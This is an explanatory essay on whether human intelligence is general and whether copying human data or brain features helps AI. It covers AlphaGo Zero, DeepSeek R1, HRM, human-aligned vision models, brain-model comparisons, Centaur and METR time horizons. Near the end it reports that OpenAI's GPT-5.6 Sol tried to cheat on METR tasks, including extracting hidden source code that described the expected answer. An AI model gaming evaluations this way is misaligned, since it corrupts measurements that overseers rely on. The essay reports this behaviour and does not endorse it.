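Much of the question of whether human intelligence is general can be tested by experiment, but only after someone specifies the range of tasks, the time allowed and the level of performance required. For example, if the "evolved modularity" view described in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* is right, people should learn a task much faster when it resembles one their ancestors faced than when it doesn't, even if the rules behind both kinds of task are equally simple.

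Some evidence suggests that human intelligence is a set of specialized abilities rather than a general one. In a reasoning puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards and have to say which ones to turn over to find out whether a rule holds. Most fail when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most succeed when it is about catching somebody who takes a benefit without meeting the requirement for it. Psychologists disagree about whether people succeed because they evolved an ability to detect cheats or just because the setting is familiar. Reading is evidence for a more general intelligence, since most children can learn to read even though writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a specialized ability to have evolved for it.

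A better test would use many invented tasks whose rules take programs of about the same length to describe, and vary only how much the tasks resemble problems that early humans faced. LeCun's description of humans as extremely specialised would be hard to defend if people learned all the tasks at about the same rate. If they learned only the tasks that resembled those early problems, Hassabis would have to use "general" in a much narrower sense.

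The dispute about specialised AI needs a different experiment. Researchers could train one system on 50 tasks and 50 specialists on one task each, with the same total data and computation, then compare them on every task. They could also give the general system and the most suitable specialist a 51st task and measure how many examples and how much computing time each needs to learn it. AlphaFold and the olympiad models can't replace this comparison, because their developers had different budgets and data.

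## Does copying humans make better problem solvers?

Whether or not human intelligence is general, copying part of it might make machines better at solving problems. Developers have trained systems on records of what people do, built networks with parts modelled on the brain, and adjusted networks to group things as people do. These methods have had quite different results.

### Learning Go with and without human games

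DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one in March 2016. One of its networks had first learned to predict expert players' moves. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and a network of random numbers. For each position, the network gives every move a probability p and estimates, as a number v between −1 and 1, who will win. A search program uses these outputs to explore 1,600 possible continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. The system plays whole games against itself this way and records each result z as 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

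(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large parameter values. The first term penalises the network for misjudging the winner, and the second for giving low probabilities to moves that the search preferred. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0, using four specialised chips against its opponent's 48.

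That score exaggerates the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of layer raised playing strength by over 600 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Using one network to predict both the moves and the winner added about 600 more.

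AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and also used some hand-written features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 4,858 for Master. From these ratings, AlphaGo Zero's expected share of wins is

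1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(5,185 − 4,858)/400)) ≈ 0.87.

AlphaGo Zero won its 100-game match against AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. This was close to the score predicted from their ratings, even though the ratings came from games with five seconds a move and the match gave each player two hours. Master's hand-written features may account for some of the gap, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training on human games.

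Silver and colleagues tested human examples more directly by training a copy of AlphaGo Zero's network to predict moves from a large collection of human games. It chose the same move as professionals in 54.3 per cent of positions, compared with 49.0 per cent for the network trained by self-play. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours.

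Predicting experts and playing well are different goals. Suppose that in some Go position 70 per cent of experts choose a move that wins half the time, while 10 per cent choose one that wins 60 per cent of the time. A network trained to predict experts scores best by giving the weaker move a probability of 70 per cent, while one trained on the results of games learns to choose the stronger move. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, and later used variations that nobody had known more often. It learned the ladder late in its training, although people learn this capturing pattern early.

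Go is unusually well suited to learning without people. Its rules are exact, so a program can easily play millions of games. Every game also has a winner, even when both players move at random, so an untrained program gets useful feedback from the start. AlphaGo Zero still had some biological influence, since it used a convolutional network, a design partly inspired by studies of the cat's visual cortex.

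*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) reports that a later program, QZero, reached about AlphaGo's level with no human games and no search during training. It trained for five months on only seven graphics processors.

### Reinforcement learning on top of human text

Many mathematical problems also have answers that a program can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model that improved at reasoning through reinforcement learning, without using worked solutions from humans. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. It scored 86.7 per cent when it answered each problem many times and only its most common answer counted.

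DeepSeek's method judges each attempt against a group of attempts at the same problem, giving it a value

A = (r − m) ÷ s,

where r is its reward for a right answer in the right format, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, A is about 1.7 for the right ones and −0.6 for the wrong ones.

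If all eight attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3, a model already trained on human text. A model that solves a problem 15.6 per cent of the time has about a 93 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. A network with random weights, choosing among more than 100,000 tokens at every step, would almost never write a correct answer. A Go program can start from random play because one side wins every game. R1-Zero could learn only because training on human text had already enabled it to solve some problems.

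R1-Zero may also have learned some of its methods from human writing. During training, its answers became longer and it began to reconsider earlier steps, often after writing a phrase such as "wait". DeepSeek hadn't given it examples of this during reinforcement learning. But people often change their minds in writing, so reinforcement learning may have strengthened a behavior the model already had.

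R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek fixed this in the full R1 model by alternating reinforcement learning with training on example answers, some of which people had helped to edit. Training the model to keep to one language reduced its accuracy somewhat. The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the finished model scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME. But the model had also had more reinforcement learning, so the examples may not have improved its mathematics, and their clearer benefit was making the answers easier to read.

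Worked examples helped small models more. DeepSeek trained several of them on R1's answers, and they did better than when they learned by reinforcement learning. A small model may solve too few hard problems to learn much by trial and error, but it can still learn from good examples. These examples came from a machine, though, so the small models benefited from imitating a better problem solver, not necessarily a human one.

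### The "era of experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton (2025) predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that learning from people will soon matter much less, and that agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning "predominantly from experience". They argue that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people already know. For example, an agent trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by appealing to spirits. To find out that an inherited idea is wrong, an agent has to act on it and observe what happens.

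Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning, so human proofs made up only about 0.1 per cent of the total. This supports their claim that most of the learning can come from a system's own experience, although human data still had a role at the beginning.

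Experience is also much harder to get outside games and mathematics. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second during its first three days of training. An agent learning to manage a farm might see one harvest a year from each field, and its mistakes would cost money. Developers can build simulators, but an agent trained in one also learns its designers' mistakes about farming. Written human knowledge of farming remains valuable because it records experience that would take an agent many years to gather.

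By October 2026 no developer appeared to have released a general-purpose language model that learned without human text. QZero, a recent system, learned without human examples, but it only plays Go. Investors seem willing to bet that more general systems will follow. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round.

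### A brain-inspired architecture and a simpler rival

In June 2025 Sapient, a research company in Singapore, published a small network that it presented as evidence for copying the brain's organisation. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes the network, HRM for short, as two connected modules, a slower one that plans and a faster one that works out details. The design was inspired by the way the brain processes information at several levels and timescales. HRM has 27 million parameters, about 25,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V3. Sapient reported that HRM solved 41 per cent of a public set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the original version of Chollet's test.

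HRM's two modules update a shared internal state and produce a draft of the answer grid. The model then either stops or repeats the process to improve the draft. It also trains on rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle. To solve a puzzle, it answers several altered copies, reverses the changes in those answers and chooses the final answer by vote. Sapient's claim that HRM needs only about 1,000 training examples doesn't count the altered copies. The training set had 960 puzzles, with up to 1,000 copies of each, so the model could train on as many as 960,000 variants.

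ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI test, examined HRM in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM solved 32 per cent of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is impressive for a model of its size, and 2 per cent of the harder ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then ran an ablation study, changing one component at a time to see how much each contributed.

| Change to the model or its training | Result on the public puzzles |
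|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one round of redrafting instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Allow up to eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on examples from the puzzles in the test | 31 per cent, down from 41 |
| Use 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4 per cent of the best score |

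The two-speed design that Sapient emphasised therefore contributed little. Even the five-point advantage may overstate its benefit, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. The redrafting loop mattered far more, especially in training. A model trained with many rounds of redrafting scored over 15 points higher even when it had to answer in a single pass.

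Later work supports this explanation. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites evidence that HRM's gains come largely from recurrence (feeding a network's output back into it) rather than from the hierarchy. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five architectures on grid puzzles. The recurrent ones, including those without a hierarchy, steadily corrected their answers over 16 steps, while the others still had more than 30 cells wrong at the end.

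A defender of HRM could reply that feedback loops are brain-like too. The brain does have many feedback connections, which Zador and colleagues suggest contribute to its efficiency. But engineers had already built such a loop into the Universal Transformer, and correcting a draft is a sensible way to solve a Sudoku whether or not brains do it. The ablation counts against copying one feature of the brain, though convolutional networks show that other borrowed features can be useful.

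Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, kept the loop and dropped both the hierarchy and the biological justification. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model uses a single small network f, which works on the puzzle x, its current answer y and a set of internal notes z. It updates the notes several times and then the answer:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated, followed by y ← f(y, z).

The cycle then starts again with the improved answer. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that this model, with about 7 million parameters, scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. It has about a quarter as many parameters as HRM, and its ARC-AGI-1 score beat the 41 per cent that Sapient had reported for HRM. However, *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that training this small model took more than 48 hours on four powerful graphics processors, more than the rules of that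 year's ARC Prize competition allowed.

When answering a puzzle, neither model is given the example grids that a person would study. It receives only the grid to transform and an identification number, which training has linked to that puzzle's rule. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that the smaller model solved nothing when given a blank or random number. Voting over 1,000 altered copies also accounted for 10.75 points of its score. The two models therefore provide little evidence about whether copying the brain could reproduce human flexibility.

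### Teaching vision models what people find similar

Developers can also change how a network represents the world without changing its architecture. A vision model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and treats pictures with similar lists as alike. This can produce odd matches. One widely used model represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, probably because the pictures share colours, textures or backgrounds.

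Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, tried to correct this with human judgements. They began with 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people, who had each looked at sets of three pictures and picked the odd one out. The pictures showed 1,854 kinds of object. If S(i, j) is the similarity of pictures i and j in a model's representation, the model's probability of grouping a and b, and so leaving out c, is

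exp S(a, b) ÷ [exp S(a, b) + exp S(a, c) + exp S(b, c)].

For instance, a model might give similarities of 2 for a lizard and a fern, 1 for the lizard and a dog, and 0 for the dog and the fern. It then picks the dog as the odd one out with a probability of about 67 per cent. If training lowers the lizard and fern's similarity to 1 and raises the lizard and dog's to 3, the model picks the fern, as most people probably would, with a probability of about 84 per cent.

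Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted a large vision model, the "teacher", so that its probabilities matched people's choices and their uncertainty. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so the team used the teacher to label 10 million new sets of three photographs, each with two from one broad group and one from another. They then trained several other models to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from what the models had already learned.

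The models agreed with people much more often after training. When the pictures came from very different categories, the least human-like model agreed with people's majority choice 36 per cent of the time before training, barely better than the one in three expected by chance. After training, every model agreed at least 65 per cent of the time, more often than individual people agreed with the majority of the others (62 per cent). The trained models also tended to be less certain about the sets that people took longer to judge.

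The models also improved at practical tasks. When they classified photographs after seeing one labelled example of each class, their accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, such as different breeds of dog. On photographs chosen because models often misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

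This is good evidence that some human-like structure can be useful, but part of the gain may come from the teacher, which was a large and capable model. A smaller model can improve by imitating such a teacher even if the teacher hasn't been adjusted to match people. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared an aligned model with one that lacked the human adjustment, and every participant agreed more often with the aligned one. This shows that the human judgements made the model more human-like. Measuring how much they improved its accuracy requires the same comparison on the practical tasks, with the teacher and the amount of training held constant.

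The tasks also favour human-like representations. People invented the categories "pet", "flower" and "animal", so a model that groups things as people do has an advantage in learning them from one example. The advantage would be smaller for sorting crystals by electrical conductivity, because people can't judge conductivity by looking.

Other studies suggest that the benefits depend on the task. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined nine models aligned by this method. On average, their accuracy at predicting people's odd-one-out choices rose from 48.0 to 57.9 per cent, and they became better at predicting activity in a visual area of the brain. But *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports, from a survey of earlier work, that aligning models with human judgements helps them find related pictures but may make them worse at telling classes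 apart. For example, a model that represents all dogs as more alike can find pictures of dogs more easily and still confuse two breeds.

In October 2026, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* reported a similar trade-off in language models that also process images. Matching their representations to human judgements raised their scores at every model size on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, but slightly lowered their performance on more general tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves warn that human judgement has flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

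### Separating human data from human-like mechanisms

Human examples have helped most early in training, particularly for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where an untrained system would almost never succeed by chance. They help much less once a system can produce good attempts of its own and a program can check them with little computation. At that stage, a system trained only to imitate people may fall short of what is possible. Human examples become useful again late in training, when the answers have to suit human readers. Human-like representations seem most useful after a vision model's general training, for sorting pictures into everyday categories with few labelled examples. Evidence for copying the brain's architecture is weaker for recent reasoning models than it was for vision.

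Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Human Go games are weaker than AlphaGo Zero's later games, and a network trained on them may play worse for that reason alone. HRM's developers gave it a supposedly human-like mechanism, but also a redrafting loop and a great many altered puzzles.

A better experiment would vary the data and the mechanism separately. Researchers could train four Go programs of the same size, with the same amount of computation. Two would learn from human games, and two from games between machines of the same playing strength as those humans. In each pair, one program would have an ordinary network, and the other would have human-like limits, such as holding only four chunks in working memory and considering only one line of play at a time. To check that these limits made those programs more human-like, the researchers would compare their mistakes and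 thinking times with people's.

The Elo ratings might come out like this:

| Training games | Ordinary network | Human-like network |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2,000 | 2,150 |
| Machine | 2,100 | 2,250 |

In these invented results, the human-like mechanism adds 150 points with either kind of game, and using human games subtracts 100 points with either kind of network. If the last figure were 2,100 instead of 2,250, the human-like network would have an advantage only when it learned from human games. That would suggest it was better at imitating human players than at learning Go.

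The researchers should repeat the test with 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million games. Griffiths's account of human limits implies that a human-like mechanism should help most when examples are scarce and might fall behind when they are plentiful. A version for language models would be harder to run, because nobody has a large library of ordinary prose that doesn't derive from humans. Proofs and puzzles generated by simple programs could replace the prose, but they would test reasoning in a much narrower field.

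## Do capable systems come to resemble human minds anyway?

If a system has to work much as people do to be good at human tasks, rejecting the human mind as a template changes little, because engineers will end up with something like it anyway. Psychology would then help predict where such systems fail. If good performance doesn't require this resemblance, a machine could do a lawyer's work well and still make mistakes no lawyer would make, and experience with people would be a poor guide to its failures.

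A machine can resemble people in its behavior, its representations or its algorithms without resembling them in the other two. For example, two people who both say that 36 plus 59 is 95 have behaved in the same way, but they may represent the numbers differently, one as columns of digits and the other as points on a line. Their algorithms may also differ, since one person may carry the 1 while the other adds 60 to 36 and subtracts 1.

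To compare behaviour, researchers give people and a model the same tasks and check how much probability the model gives to the answers people chose, including wrong ones. To compare representations, they record brain activity while people read or look at pictures, and take the numbers x₁ to xₙ inside the model for the same items. They then look for weights that make

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

match the recordings, and test those weights on new items. Because recordings are noisy, researchers often divide the resulting correlation by the highest one the noise allows, so a correlation of 0.3 counts as 50 per cent if the ceiling is 0.6. To compare algorithms, they change an intermediate step inside the model and see whether the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. They can seldom do this to people, so they infer human algorithms mostly from errors and response times.

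### Language models and brain recordings

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to be better at predicting the recordings, and in some of the data the best models did nearly as well as noise in the recordings allows. One interpretation is that brains and language models both predict what comes next. This fits predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and uses its errors to correct itself.

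Unexpected words produce distinctive brain responses, and *Linguistics and human brain* reports that even simple models, which estimate each word's probability from the few words before it, predict some of these responses reliably. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* questions whether prediction explains the match between language models and brain activity. Within a language model, the representations that were best at predicting the next word were not the best at predicting brain activity. The paper suggests instead that language models learn to represent many features of language, and that brain activity reflects those features too.

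Later studies found limits to the 2021 result. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed some of the same recordings. Scans taken close together in time tend to look alike, so a model can seem to predict the brain well if researchers fit and test it on neighbouring sentences. With the data split that way, a simple measure of closeness in time predicted the recordings better than the language models did. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi, Schrimpf and colleagues followed models of eight sizes through training. The models' match with the brain's language areas tracked their grasp of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning. The link between this match and next-word prediction weakened once the models surpassed human language proficiency.

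### Better vision, poorer match

Early studies of vision also found that networks that recognised objects more accurately matched the brain more closely, in that they better predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in object recognition. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this trend had reversed. They compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys, and the more accurate networks generally predicted the neurons' activity less well. For example, a network that classified 84.9 per cent of test photographs correctly was no better at predicting it than one that classified 74.3 per cent correctly.

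The monkeys' neurons responded to faces, other objects and cues that tend to accompany faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that best matched these neurons responded strongly to backgrounds. A background can help classify a photograph, since an object surrounded by water is more likely to be a fish than a sofa. A network can therefore gain accuracy from cues that this part of a monkey's brain uses less.

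Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, and the neurons came from areas chosen for their response to faces, so these recordings would be weak evidence on their own. But Linsley and colleagues found the same decline in three other sets of recordings. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), a later review by Linsley and two colleagues, reports that the match with primate vision has levelled off or worsened as networks have reached human accuracy.

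Training can prevent this decline. Linsley and colleagues also trained six networks with a penalty for relying on parts of a picture that people hadn't found useful for recognising the object. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than any of the others. But they became more human-like because researchers trained them to, as did the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues aligned with human judgements.

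### Reading times

People take longer to read words they don't expect. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal,

−log₂ p,

where p is the probability a language model gives the word in its context. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 13 models from two families with two sets of reading times. The larger models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people took to read it. In particular, they underestimated the time people spend on names.

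Suppose a novel gives the full name of an obscure Victorian engineer. After reading his first name, a small model gives his surname a probability of 1/64, a surprisal of six bits. A large model that has memorised the name gives the surname a probability of 1/2, a surprisal of one bit. If each bit slows a reader by 4 milliseconds, the small model predicts a delay of 24 milliseconds and the large one predicts 4. Most readers have never heard of the engineer, so the small model's prediction is closer to their actual delay.

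Oh (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, attributes the poorer fit mainly to the amount of training data. Most models of a modern size fit reading times best after about two billion tokens, or roughly 1.5 billion words. That is about 15 times BabyLM's child-sized limit, but a tiny fraction of Llama 3's training text. Further training made the fit worse, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text for a long time.

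Large models may still contain more human-like expectations than their final output suggests. In 2025 Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues extracted word predictions from the middle layers of large models. These fitted reading times at least as well as small models' predictions did, which seriously challenges the claim that larger models are less human-like inside. But a large model has dozens of layers, and testing them all gives researchers more chances to find a good fit.

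### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to match human behaviour is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made by further training a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. *Nature* published the work in 2025. The training data described 160 psychology experiments in ordinary language and included more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers kept the original parameters fixed and trained only an added set, equal to 0.15 per cent of their number.

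Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10 per cent of participants left out of its training. They scored each model by the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44 (a typical probability of 64 per cent), specialised psychological models scored 0.56 (57 per cent), and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56 per cent).

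Centaur also did better than the other models when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a familiar task, or added a third option to a two-option task. Its success in a new field is less clear. On questions based on the logical reasoning part of the US law school admission test, which Binz and colleagues had kept out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92 (lower is better). The real test has five options per question. If the experiment kept all five, giving each an equal probability would have scored ln 5, or about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

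Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) criticises the inference that a model that reproduces people's behaviour shares their mental mechanisms. Other critics looked for evidence that Centaur works differently from people. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage around eight. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give one particular answer every time, and found that Centaur often still predicted what people had chosen under the original instructions. It may have relied on patterns in each person's earlier choices, which were included in its input in the main test. For example, someone who has picked the left-hand option nine times is likely to pick it again.

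Binz and colleagues partly answer this by having Centaur complete three experiments using only its own earlier choices. It explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did, and its strategy varied between runs much as strategies vary between people. This is good evidence that Centaur can imitate people in these experiments, but they trained it to do so. Llama, the model before that training, is more relevant to whether capable systems become human-like anyway, and it predicted people's choices slightly less well than psychologists' much smaller models.

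### A workspace inside language models

People can report and reason with only a small part of what their brains are doing. Global workspace theory explains this by proposing that many specialised processes run outside awareness, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced in *A global workspace in language models* that its Claude models had developed something similar without being designed to.

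The evidence is in a long technical paper. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model more likely to use a particular word at some later point. For each layer of the network, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h_layer,

where h_layer is the list of numbers at that layer and h_final is the list at the last layer. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first affects the second. Averaging over 1,000 texts picks out what a pattern usually leads the model to say and filters out its effect in any one text.

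When Gurnee and colleagues told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, this method detected "nine" and then "seven" in its middle layers, although neither word appeared in the output. When they replaced the pattern for Spanish with the one for French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French but still continued it in Spanish. When they removed the most active patterns, the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on questions that require several unwritten reasoning steps fell to near zero. This split between abilities resembles the human division between deliberate thought and automatic skill.

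The patterns account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity, and about 25 are active at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that several patterns can belong to one idea. They cite a further analysis that found about six distinct ideas, which is closer to the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory. They suggest that brains and language models may both have arrived at a universal solution to flexible reasoning. Both helped develop global workspace theory, so they have an interest in its success.

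Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has subjective experience or the brain's architecture. They found no clearly separate modules of the kind the theory describes. The brain sustains its workspace with feedback loops, but information passes through a language model's layers in one direction for each token. The model can also access its earlier internal states without loss, while the contents of human working memory fade within seconds.

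In the same commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he reproduced the central findings in Qwen, an open model from another company, so they are unlikely to be specific to Claude. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some representations are more available to the model for reasoning and report, but they want more evidence that these form a single workspace. The method selects patterns that strongly affect later output, so their wide influence is not very surprising.

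### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates that the answer is "near 92". The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to the numbers from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, because no other number in that range ends in 5.

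Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, and it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the one, and added the tens. When they traced the calculation again with this question included, they found the same two paths. The model had learned to explain addition by predicting what people write about it, and to do addition by whatever method training produced. Its answer and explanation were human-like, but most of its algorithm wasn't. It did resemble human arithmetic in how it found the last digit, since the model seems to have memorised sums of single digits, as many people do.

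The mismatch between method and explanation is not unusual, and Dehaene and Naccache compare it to experiments in which people confidently explain choices they never made. A model may also use a different method when it writes out its working. Gurnee and colleagues found that removing the workspace patterns did much less harm to a model's mathematics when the model wrote down each step, probably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally. The example therefore shows how one model does sums without writing out the steps, and it may not apply to longer written reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues also say the tracing method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

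### Data, problems or measures?

The simplest explanation for these resemblances is that language models learn from human writing. This accounts well for the story about carrying the one, but less well for the two-path method of addition, which few people would write down.

Another possibility is that the same problem tends to produce the same solution. Any system that reasons in several steps needs somewhere to store intermediate results, and storing them in a form that many processes can use is efficient. The dopamine recordings are an older example, since engineers had developed the learning algorithm before anyone recognised its error signal in monkeys.

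If the structure of problems fully explained why AI systems resemble human minds, the resemblance should keep increasing as systems improve. The studies of vision and reading instead suggest that it increases until systems approach human performance, then levels off or declines. We would expect this from Griffiths's account of human limits, because a model that has read thousands of times more than any person can benefit from memorising names that human readers have to work out.

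Some of the resemblance may also come from how researchers measure it. They can compare a model with a brain by weighting the model's internal numbers to match brain recordings. A model can have thousands of these numbers, while a study may use only a few hundred sentences. With more weights than sentences, researchers can usually match the recordings they fit even if the numbers are random. Testing on new sentences removes most of this problem, but a model and a brain can still appear alike because both respond to something simple, such as sentence length.

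An experiment on addition could help separate these explanations. Researchers would train three networks of the same design. The first would learn from sums that people had worked out in writing, mistakes included. The second would learn from correct sums generated by a program, and the third from those same sums with their answers shuffled. The researchers would then fit each network's internal numbers to brain recordings of people doing new sums. The table shows which networks should match the recordings well under each explanation.

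| Training data | Shared data | Shared problem structure | Flexible measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's written working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correct sums from a program | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sums with shuffled answers | No | No | Yes |

More than one explanation could be partly right, in which case the size of the differences would matter. The researchers should also test each network at several stages of training to see whether the match declines once the network adds more accurately than people. To compare algorithms, they could alter the part of each network that represents the last digit and check whether only that digit of the answer changes. They could then compare the network's errors with people's, which are more common in sums that need a carry.

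Researchers could test the workspace in a similar way by training a model entirely on proofs and puzzles generated by simple programs, then looking for the patterns that Gurnee and colleagues found. If the patterns appeared, human writing could not be the cause. If they didn't, the models that Silver and Sutton predict, which learn mostly from their own experience, might have much less in common with human minds than today's language models do.

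## Does replacing intellectual work take agents?

Drexler and the writers who expect agents to win agree that AI will take over much of today's intellectual work, so rapid progress alone isn't evidence for either side. But their arguments lead to different predictions about who makes the decisions along the way, some of which can be checked against the record of 2025 and 2026.

| | If bounded services are enough | If the work takes agents |
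|---|---|---|
| Length of unattended work | Grows, but each job has a set end | Grows, and jobs merge into open-ended ones |
| Human decisions per finished product | Fall, but people keep the main ones | Fall towards none |
| Choice of the next task | People | Software |
| Removing people from the main decisions | Saves little or makes results worse | Gives more output for the same cost |

Of the four tests, the length of unattended work has the most data but is the weakest, because a system could work alone for a month on a job that a person defined and will check.

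### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures what models can do by how long the same tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve of the form

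P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and b is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and the first four figures below date from then. In March it corrected a mistake, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

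| Model | Released or tested | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks both shorter and longer than that, and a strong model fails few of them. If a set had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points and could move the estimated horizon by many hours.

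Cheating causes a different problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a system can run alone. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours to build a workplace messaging app like Slack. That claim is about running time, so it doesn't contradict METR's much shorter horizons for that year's models. METR also points out that a thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at once.

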